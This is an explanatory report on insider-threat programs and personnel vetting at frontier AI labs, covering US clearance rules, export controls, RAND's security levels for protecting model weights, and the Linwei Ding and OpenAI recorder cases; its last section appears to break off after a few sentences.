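# Insider-threat programs and personnel vetting at frontier AI labs

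## What vetting, clearances and insider-threat programs are

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Foreign governments and rival firms want what these companies hold, and some employees already have authorized access to it. An insider-threat program is an organization's ongoing effort to prevent, detect and respond to harm by people with such access. Personnel vetting, one part of the program, means checking a person's identity, history, finances and foreign ties before granting access, and sometimes again later. Governments have long run such programs to protect classified information. AI labs are private employers with an international workforce, and most of what they protect is not classified, so government methods only partly suit them.

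### What an insider could take

The best-known target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes them in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) as numerical parameters that make some operations count more heavily than others. Producing the weights takes an enormous amount of computing, but they are then stored in files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without its developer, who has no way to recall the copy. The thief avoids the cost of training, escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits, and can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

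A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes, and moving that much data out of a company tends to leave traces, which helps defenders. Algorithmic methods are harder to guard because a training recipe, or the trick that kept an unstable training run from failing, may fit on one page or in somebody's memory. Staff may also know chip and data-center designs, which were at issue in the case of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. They may also know what the company plans to release, where it will build, and which of its defenses are weak.

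### Kinds of insider

An insider is anyone with authorized access to an organization's premises, systems or secrets, including contractors. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) goes a little further: CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* also counts people who used to have access, which matters when a researcher leaves with years of unpublished results in their head. Beyond that, specialists have no common vocabulary. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance's *Categories of Insider Threats* complains that organizations typically make up their own categories. For an AI lab, five kinds of insider are worth keeping apart:

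- A person whom a state has placed. An intelligence service pays for a student's degree and steers the student toward a job at a lab.
- An employee whom a state recruits or coerces after hiring. Police in the employee's home country visit the parents, and a request for files follows.
- An employee who steals for gain. An engineer copies chip designs shortly before leaving to found a competitor.
- A careless employee. A researcher puts a set of weights on a personal laptop to finish an experiment over the weekend.
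- An employee who discloses out of conscience. A safety researcher gives a journalist internal test results, believing that the company is hiding a danger.

One person can fit two of these descriptions, since a thief who wants to get rich may look to a foreign government for the money. The remedies still differ, and vetting does little about carelessness, for which *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview of the research, suggests better training, better procedures and more engaged workers. Employees who act on conscience are harder to classify. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* lists unauthorized disclosure of information as a harm alongside espionage and sabotage, so a program that adopts the whole list will put a newspaper's source in the same category as a spy, even though the law protects some disclosures of wrongdoing.

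### Four measures that people often confuse

Pre-employment vetting happens once, before access begins. The employer, or a firm it hires, confirms the applicant's identity, contacts former employers, looks for criminal records and debts, and may ask about foreign ties. These checks cover the applicant's past and can expose a false degree or an undisclosed post at a foreign institute, but a well-prepared applicant with genuine papers will probably pass.

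Continuous vetting means repeated or automatic checks on people who already have access. In the Defense Department's version, computers run record checks on an ongoing basis and each person updates a long questionnaire every five years, according to the *FAQs* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles clearances for company staff. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), the presidential order behind the US clearance system, gives the reason for repeating checks: "circumstances and characteristics may change dramatically over time."

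A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information. It is a legal status that no company can confer, though in conversation people use the term for any strict background check.

Access controls and monitoring limit what people can reach and record what they do, regardless of their character. The main principle is compartmentalization, which gives each person access only to the secrets their work requires. A lab might also require two people to approve any transfer of model weights, cap how much data can leave a server, and log every access. These controls work against spies, thieves and careless researchers, but they are weakest against the few people whose job is to move weights or run the controls.

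An insider-threat program combines these measures with others, such as guarding buildings and training staff to recognize recruitment attempts. It should also cover dismissals, because a dismissed employee may have a grievance and still have a working password. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA's revised guide has new material on involuntary departures, AI and remote work.

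### How a US clearance works

Individuals cannot apply for a clearance. A company with a classified contract must first decide that an employee's work on it requires classified information, and only then can the government process that person. The company can also put forward a candidate who is not yet an employee but has accepted a written job offer.

The depth of the investigation depends on the level of access. For Confidential and Secret, the two lower levels, investigators check national and local agency records and the person's credit. Top Secret requires a broader background investigation, which also checks records on a spouse or live-in partner. Applicants account for ten years of employment without gaps, including any job that ended badly.

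A trained official, the adjudicator, then decides using the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4, which set out thirteen areas of concern. Under foreign influence, adjudicators consider whether relatives, friends, business or property abroad could divide a person's loyalty or give a foreign government a hold over them. They also consider which country is involved, and they count deep and long-standing ties to the United States in the applicant's favor. Foreign preference covers acts such as taking a post in a foreign government, though dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone. Financial considerations include unpaid debts and wealth with no known source, which may be a sign of payment for secrets. Other guidelines deal with allegiance, drug use, criminal conduct and the past handling of protected information. Lying on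 the forms falls under personal conduct, and refusing to answer investigators' questions truthfully normally leads to an unfavorable decision.

Adjudicators weigh all of this together, favorable and unfavorable, under the guidelines' whole-person concept. SEAD-4 allows one serious concern to be enough to disqualify someone, so RAND, a research organization, is a little generous in summarizing the concept as meaning that no single issue disqualifies a person automatically. Any remaining doubt goes against the applicant, a rule that by design turns away some trustworthy people. Company employees can challenge an unfavorable decision at a hearing before an administrative judge, where they can cross-examine witnesses, and can then appeal to a board. Applicants whom a private employer rejects on a suspicion ordinarily have no comparable recourse.

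Only US citizens can hold a clearance. However, Executive Order 12968 lets an agency with a compelling reason give limited access to classified information to non-citizens with special expertise. The United States must be able to release the information to their own country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of their lives. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, this Limited Access Authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers one program or project and ends with it. DCSA does not regard it as a clearance.

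Even someone with a Top Secret clearance may see a particular piece of classified information only if they also have a need-to-know, which means that an authorized holder of that information has determined that their work requires it. Companies that compartmentalize information apply the same idea, but without the legal force.

### Why a lab cannot clear its own staff

DCSA says companies cannot grant, deny or revoke clearances. A company also needs its own clearance before any of its employees can see classified information, and it cannot apply for one itself. Under a federal regulation, the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the access must serve a legitimate government need. The company must also put US citizens in charge of its facility security and its insider-threat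 program, and those officials need clearances themselves.

A lab with a classified defense contract can meet all these requirements, and some of its staff may well hold clearances. It could not use the contract to clear its whole research division, because Executive Order 12968 prohibits requesting clearances beyond what the work requires. The model weights are the company's trade secrets, and a clearance has no legal bearing on who may access them unless the government classifies the weights.

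Proposals for labs, including RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, have to work within this limit. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that labs adapt the government's criteria, SEAD-4, for their most sensitive roles. Labs would have more difficulty getting the government's investigative powers. People with access to classified information must give written consent for investigators to obtain their bank, credit and foreign-travel records in certain circumstances, such as unexplained wealth. Adjudicators can also use counterintelligence files. A company's security team relies mostly on what applicants volunteer and what the team can lawfully buy or look up.

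### Nationality and the deemed-export rule

Export law can also restrict which employees have access to certain technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts technology exports, and its regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. Release includes letting someone inspect the material or discussing it with them, so an explanation at a whiteboard can qualify. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee.

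An employer applying the rule first checks whether the technology is on the control list. It then determines a foreign person's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen generally counts as Canadian. Finally, it checks whether sending the technology to that country would require a license. If not, sharing it with the employee does not require one either, as BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* confirms. The regulations do not cover published work or basic research that its authors intend to publish. The exemption for research ends once a company decides to keep the results proprietary, so a lab that stops publishing a line of research brings that work under the regulations.

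In January 2025 Commerce created an export control on the weights of closed models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control exempted releases to permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a group of close partner countries. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but a year later GAO found that it was still in the regulations. Labs can also run into the deemed-export problem without releasing weights. For instance, a model's answers during a test of its knowledge of biological weapons may themselves be controlled technology, according to Just Security. The government can also restrict particular models, as it did on June 12, 2026, when BIS told Anthropic that it needed a license to release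 two of its models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

A restriction of that kind sorts people by legal status, while vetting examines an individual's conduct and ties. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, the deemed-export rule can require a license for a Chinese citizen on a work visa who has had no dealings with Chinese institutions for fifteen years, but it does not apply to a colleague with a green card who spends every summer at a state laboratory in Beijing. An investigator would worry about the colleague. Export law and clearance law also differ on green-card holders. Export law treats them much like citizens, but clearance law makes them ineligible.

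Export law includes a form of individual vetting. Employers outside the United States may, on certain conditions, share controlled technology with staff from third countries after screening them for "substantive contacts" with a list of states that includes China and Russia. Such contacts include regular travel to those states, continuing business relationships, a salary from there or a home there. Under the regulation, nationality does not in itself prohibit access. A lab in California cannot use this route for its own foreign staff. Sorting by nationality is cheap and predictable, and individual vetting still takes geography into account, since SEAD-4 treats a mother in Shanghai as a greater concern than a mother in Toronto.

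### An employee recruited three years after hiring

Suppose a lab hires an engineer who is a US citizen with no debts, no relatives abroad and excellent references. She passes every check because there is nothing to find. Three years later, a friendly consultant she meets at an overseas conference pays her to write a report on published research, then another, and then asks how her team trains its models.

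Stricter initial vetting would have made no difference. The deemed-export rule never limited her own access, because she is a citizen. If she holds a clearance, the original investigation is as out of date as the lab's, so only later checks can help. Continuous vetting might find money she cannot explain, but it might also find nothing if the consultant pays in cash. Her next full questionnaire is still two years away on the government's timetable.

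Reporting offers a better chance, especially early. Cleared employees must report anyone who seeks unauthorized access to classified information, and *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, also makes them responsible for reporting worrying behavior in colleagues. A lab can write similar duties into its own policies. Whether people comply depends on what happens to those who come forward. Under SEAD 4, prompt reporting counts in a person's favor, which matters most when a recruiter threatens an employee's family and no payment appears in bank records. An employee in that position has done nothing wrong yet, and will keep quiet if speaking up means losing the job.

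Access controls do not depend on anyone noticing her change of heart. She can reach the weights only if her work requires them, and even then a second person must approve the transfer and an unusual download may set off an alarm. No log will record what she tells the consultant over dinner about the training methods she remembers. Compartmentalization can only limit in advance how much she knows about them.

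## What the proposals ask labs to do

Most proposals for protecting labs from insiders take their terms from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier labs, about how an attacker might steal a model's weights and what would prevent it. Only two were insider-threat experts. The report lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each capacity has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), so a lab at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker.

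OC1 is roughly one person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. RAND also puts insiders in OC3, because an employee has less money and skill but already has access, and defending against the two costs about the same. OC4 is a standard operation by a leading intelligence service, with 100 people, a year and $10 million. The most capable states can run more than 100 of these a year. OC5 is one of such a state's few highest-priority operations, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion over several years. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service therefore belongs in OC4 or OC5, even though RAND lists insiders under OC3.

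### Attacks that work through people

Five of the 38 vectors come under human intelligence. RAND scored each from 1 to 5 by the chance that a single operation would succeed, in steps of 20 percentage points. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent.

| Attack vector | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
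| Extortion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organizational leverage | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organizationally approved access | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Candidate placement means training someone to win a job at the target company. Organizational leverage means gaining influence over the company, for instance by investing in it and then pushing for a partnership that gives access to its systems. In the last vector, some or all of the company's leaders agree to provide access, perhaps for payment.

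Vetting before hiring is mainly a defense against candidate placement, which RAND considers unlikely to succeed below OC4. RAND scores bribery and extortion at 4 even at OC3, and both can work on people who passed every check when they joined. Recruiters can also hide who they work for. In RAND's example, a recruiter targets an employee who thinks AI should advance more slowly, a view no record check would flag. The recruiter pretends to have the same aim and invents a scheme that seems to serve it.

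The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts' answers on human intelligence varied widely. An attack counts as a success if it helped, even if the weights were not stolen. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, which has no background checks, so the table cannot show how much vetting would lower the odds of success. The experts did generally agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

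### Personnel measures from SL1 to SL5

SL1 includes basic security training when employees join. SL2 adds regular training and staged phishing attempts, but allows the full development team to access the weights. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, but warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and the first with vetting. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and "extensive screening every six months" for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It does not specify what the screening should cover, and refers labs to CISA's guide for the insider-threat program as a whole. RAND also recommends training employees to report suspicious behavior. It cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases,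 people had noticed worrying behavior or changes before the arrest. This supports training people to report, though it seems that in most cases nobody noticed anything.

RAND sets numerical limits on access at SL3:

- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through an interface that restricts how much data comes out.
- At most 50 may work with the weights directly, on a network with no outside connection.
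- At most 20 may make copies. Each full copy also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Limiting how much data researchers can take out matters as much as limiting how many researchers have access. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might receive a quota of one gigabyte a month. A researcher who used it all to steal a one-terabyte model would need about 83 years, and 50 researchers working together would need 20 months. RAND advises labs to assume that a tenth of the data, or less, might be enough for a thief. At a tenth, the lone researcher would need about eight years and the group would need two months. Such a limit makes a lab less dependent on judging each researcher's character correctly, but it does little to stop a large conspiracy.

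SL4 adds a two-tier insider-threat program. The first tier covers everyone with access to the company's network or code, and should match the policy that the US government imposes on agencies handling classified information. The second covers people with direct access to the weights, and is modeled on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the Defense Department uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND expects this tier to include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. It also recommends occasional integrity tests. RAND concedes that it is unclear how well these tests predict misconduct, but says that some kinds deter it.

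Other SL4 measures address risks from investors and senior officials that ordinary staff vetting would miss. Under these measures, labs would vet investors, and employees would know whom to contact outside the company if they suspected illegitimate access, for example the FBI if a senior official was involved.

At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material receive physical protection and counterintelligence support, which makes them harder to threaten. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

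RAND does not list security clearances among its personnel measures at any level. It comes closest at SL5, where systems that hold or can reach the weights need protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information in special compartments. RAND says that government accreditation is unnecessary, and the specification it cites covers how to build and manage secure rooms. In government, the people working in such rooms hold clearances. A lab following the recommendation would have to decide what to use instead of clearances, because RAND does not specify a substitute.

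The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be in the low tens, well under RAND's limit of 100, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. RAND presents its thresholds as a starting point for security teams, not as a standard, and this disagreement is a good reason to treat them that way.

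### Calls for clearances and a private substitute

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, calling for researchers to undergo extreme vetting, hold security clearances, and work in secure rooms under constant monitoring. He argued that labs would need the government to reach that standard. Because a company cannot obtain clearances for unclassified work, his proposal would require the government to classify much of a lab's research.

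Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, made a narrower request in 2025. His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that CISA and DCSA develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, without slowing hiring too much. He expects that this may need exceptions to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees privately run reactors, as a precedent. He also wants faster clearances for key people in the industry so that intelligence agencies can warn labs about specific threats, which requires only a few cleared people at each lab.

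The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has tried to work out what a company could do by itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), assigns every position in a lab one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone would complete a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's long clearance questionnaire, and the lab would check the answers against sources that a private company can lawfully use. For the top two levels, the lab would also interview the person and their references.

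Obligations increase with the level. Employees at the third level report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. Those at the fourth also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Only people at the fifth level may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. The draft calls this status a "SenL-5 clearance", although it is not a government clearance.

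Thiergart and colleagues propose repeating the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. That is less than half as often as RAND recommends at SL3 for people with sensitive access, even though the Task Force is planning for a much stronger attacker. The Task Force also adds continuous monitoring, which can trigger a new screening at any time. The gap between the recommended intervals suggests that neither proposal had a settled practice to follow.

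The draft describes its scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance program, but expresses doubt that this is strong enough. It lists as an open question whether SL5 requires government involvement, through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. It also leaves unsettled how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, which is a large part of the problem because so many researchers come from abroad.

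### Protecting what people know

Limits on output protect large files, but not a training method that someone can explain in a minute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to techniques and design know-how, with 44 attack vectors and five matching "insight security levels". These insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and RAND considers them "far harder to contain" than weights.

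Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization as the main defense. A lab would decide which insights to protect and limit where a complete account of each one exists. Labs would start formally classifying insights and applying insider-risk controls at the third level. At the fourth and fifth levels, the authors expect that labs could need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might require government support and years of preparation.

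At SL3, RAND's limits on access to weights involve at most a few hundred people, only 20 of whom may have the power to copy them. But a new training method may be useful to most of the research staff, and the lab wants them to use it. If the lab protects the method as strictly as the weights, it must either vet many more people intensively or keep colleagues from learning things that would help their work.

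### Matching the checks to the access

Just Security published a more modest plan in July 2026, based on the technology control plans that defense contractors and chipmakers already use. A technology control plan sets out who at a company may access export-controlled technology and on what conditions. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Under conventional plans, companies track who opened which files. An AI lab would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file.

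Vetting would depend on the harm a person's access could cause. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search for their names on government restriction lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed, similar to the screening for "substantive contacts" in export law. The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks. For them, a lab could adapt the SEAD-4 guidelines and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

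Passing these checks would not replace an export license where the law requires one. Each license application covers one foreign person, who must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects labs to exclude some employees from certain weapons-related tests but let them keep general access to models.

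The plan costs less than the Task Force's because most employees get only a quick check. But it starts from export law, so a lab that adopted it only to comply could overlook US citizens, such as the engineer recruited three years after hiring. Grading by access works equally well for citizens, and a lab worried about espionage would have to apply it to them too.

### Who can carry out the checks

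Labs that want to investigate foreign ties may face legal difficulties. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer uses an outside firm's investigative report on a person. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written consent, and let the person ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate."

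The concern is reasonable, because a report might reveal which contacts raised suspicion and how an investigator learned of them, and an actual agent could pass that on. But the duties Just Security describes still allow the inquiry, and they protect people against bad information. An investigator can confuse two researchers with the same name, or mistake an ordinary university post for a military one. Applicants for private jobs ordinarily get no hearing, so a copy of the report may be their only chance to find and correct such an error.

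Just Security suggests two ways around the difficulty. Congress could override the state's procedural requirements only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Or the government could do the sensitive part of the vetting, keep the evidence, and send the lab only a recommendation about access. The second option would give labs the counterintelligence information they lack, but it would leave a rejected employee with even less to challenge than ICRAA now provides, unless the government added an appeal process.

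The president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 in June 2026, a week before the export-control letter to Anthropic. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of assistance.

It is not clear that any lab has received this help. In July, Just Security was still discussing what would follow "if" the memorandum led to it, and no lab appears to have announced such an arrangement since. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, listed vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the areas that need cooperation between government and industry. The industry, government and civil-society leaders consulted for the paper did not rate vetting among the ten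 most important areas. They ranked confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them, fourth.

### What labs have built

Labs' public commitments fell well short of these proposals in 2025. Nevo noted then that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, a level that by RAND's definition doesn't cover insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models that significantly raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Nevo blames competition, since a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Nevo also blames the fact that a lab bears only part of the damage from a theft.

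Hiring since then suggests that at least one lab takes the threat more seriously. Anthropic reportedly made 9 counterintelligence hires in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 so far in 2026, and labs have reportedly recruited from US intelligence agencies. Anthropic's total of 56 is substantial compared with RAND's SL4 benchmark of about 100 people in the entire security team, including at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level attackers. But the hiring figures don't show whom the company screens, how often, or what it does with a worrying result. Former intelligence officers know how a recruiter approaches a target, but they no longer have access to their old agency's files.

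Security leaders at the labs have also helped shape the stricter proposals. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer for their contributions, but note that a contribution is not an endorsement. The Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

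## Espionage cases and what vetting could have caught

The argument for vetting AI lab staff depends on four premises:

1. Foreign states are trying to get what the labs hold.
2. Insiders can take things that outsiders cannot.
3. Vetting identifies hostile insiders before they do serious damage.
4. The loss that vetting prevents is greater than the cost of vetting.

Whether the benefits of vetting outweigh its drawbacks depends on how it affects recruitment, fairness and openness. The other three premises are mostly factual. The most detailed public evidence on them comes from two criminal cases, one at Google and one at OpenAI.

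### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to write software for the data centers where it trains large models. He began copying internal files to a personal cloud account on May 21, 2022, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges. He pasted material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors said this got around the software Google uses to catch data leaks. The uploads continued until May 2, 2023.

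On June 13, 2022, the head of a young Chinese technology company emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and helped the company raise money. By the end of May 2023 he was running an AI company of his own while still employed by Google. He presented it to investors in Beijing that November. In December a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, so that he seemed to be at work in the United States while he was in China.

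Google locked Ding out of its network in late 2023 after learning of a public presentation he had given to investors in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors widened the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

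The stolen files concerned chips and data centers, not model weights. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Someone with these files could build a better machine for training models but would still have to train them. RAND's limits on access to weights would not have protected any of the files.

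Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on August 20, 2026, acquitting him of all seven counts, but left the theft convictions in place. At a hearing in June, Chhabria had noted that Ding uploaded the files by spring 2023, while the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The judge found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). At most, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government." Accounts written between January and August that call him a convicted spy are out of date.

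Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions do not undermine the judge's finding, because sanctions do not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

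### What Google could have noticed

A hiring check in 2019 would probably have cleared Ding, because the dealings with Chinese companies that prosecutors described began in 2022, and any interest in Chinese government money came later. In 2019, an employer would have had little reason to reject him except his citizenship, which would also have ruled out every other Chinese engineer.

Continuous vetting would have had more to find: Ding's job offer from a foreign company, his months of fundraising abroad, and his own business. But Ding began copying files 23 days before the emails about the job offer, so even a check that uncovered the offer immediately would have come too late for the first files, though it could have prevented more than ten months of further uploads. Google would also have needed Ding or someone else to tell it about the private emails. Prosecutors said Ding lied to an investigator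 about having Google documents on his personal computer, so he might well have lied on a questionnaire.

Monitoring had the best chance of catching Ding. Prosecutors counted 1,255 copied documents, an average of about 25 a week over the period, and he uploaded each from a company laptop to an account outside Google's control. Google could also have compared the December badge scan with other evidence of where he was. He was discovered through his own publicity, 18 months after the first upload.

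Ding's lawyers pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files. They argued that Google had therefore not taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets, as trade-secret law requires, but the jury was not persuaded. The number still matters for vetting, because no company can investigate that many people in depth. Google could have limited the files to the teams that used them, but Ding worked on data-center software and would still have had access to some of them.

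### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television in a conference room used by its executives. On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in 2025. OpenAI fired him, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

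ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarizes the evidence in the criminal complaint. Security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. He used a workplace tool to look up buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. According to the complaint, he also left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder elsewhere in the building.

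When prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail, they added that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also said he had planned to fly to Riyadh on October 12 on a one-way ticket that the Saudi government had booked. They wrote that his motive might have been to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. On October 19, Judge Alex Tse ruled that Alfozan might flee and ordered him held.

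Tse changed course on November 24 and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, requiring him to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense wrongly assumed the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

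The bail ruling did not decide guilt, and no court has yet tested whether Alfozan planted the recorder. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or theft. OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. But OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, and its investigation was still under way. Its statement also does not cover whatever the executives said while the recorder was running.

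### What OpenAI could have noticed

According to his LinkedIn profile, Alfozan had worked at Meta before OpenAI, so the usual reference checks might have been reassuring. If the prosecutors' account is true, the royal contact is the kind of tie that is a concern under SEAD-4. A question about foreign contacts could have revealed it if the contact began before he was hired and he answered honestly.

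Continuous vetting is better suited to catching the recruitment attempts, if the lab requires staff to report them. But a skilled AI engineer can expect job offers from many countries, and an offer is not evidence of spying. The company had no access to other alleged signs. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build and encrypt a recorder, and an employer should not be reading that account.

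The signs inside the building were easier to see, but each had an innocent explanation. Employees look up meeting rooms every day and walk past rooms they are not allowed to enter. The pattern looked suspicious only after OpenAI found the recorder and had a reason to look for a pattern. The company then moved quickly. It said that it identified the employee, who had planted the device only a few days before. Physical searches and cameras revealed what a questionnaire could not, though the room had no camera when the device was planted.

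Some OpenAI staff had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people cited in Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). They took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, arguing that controls were so weak that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The sources are anonymous, and they spoke after an embarrassing incident that made the warnings look prescient. Better vetting would not have fixed the weak controls they described. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew a similar lesson from the bugging case and called for tighter limits on what employees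 can access.

### Do states target labs, and do they need insiders?

Neither case proves that a state has placed or recruited someone inside an AI developer. As far as the evidence shows, Ding stole for personal gain, and the claims about Alfozan's Saudi ties remain untested. The November 2026 allegations involve Nvidia, which is a chip company rather than an AI developer.

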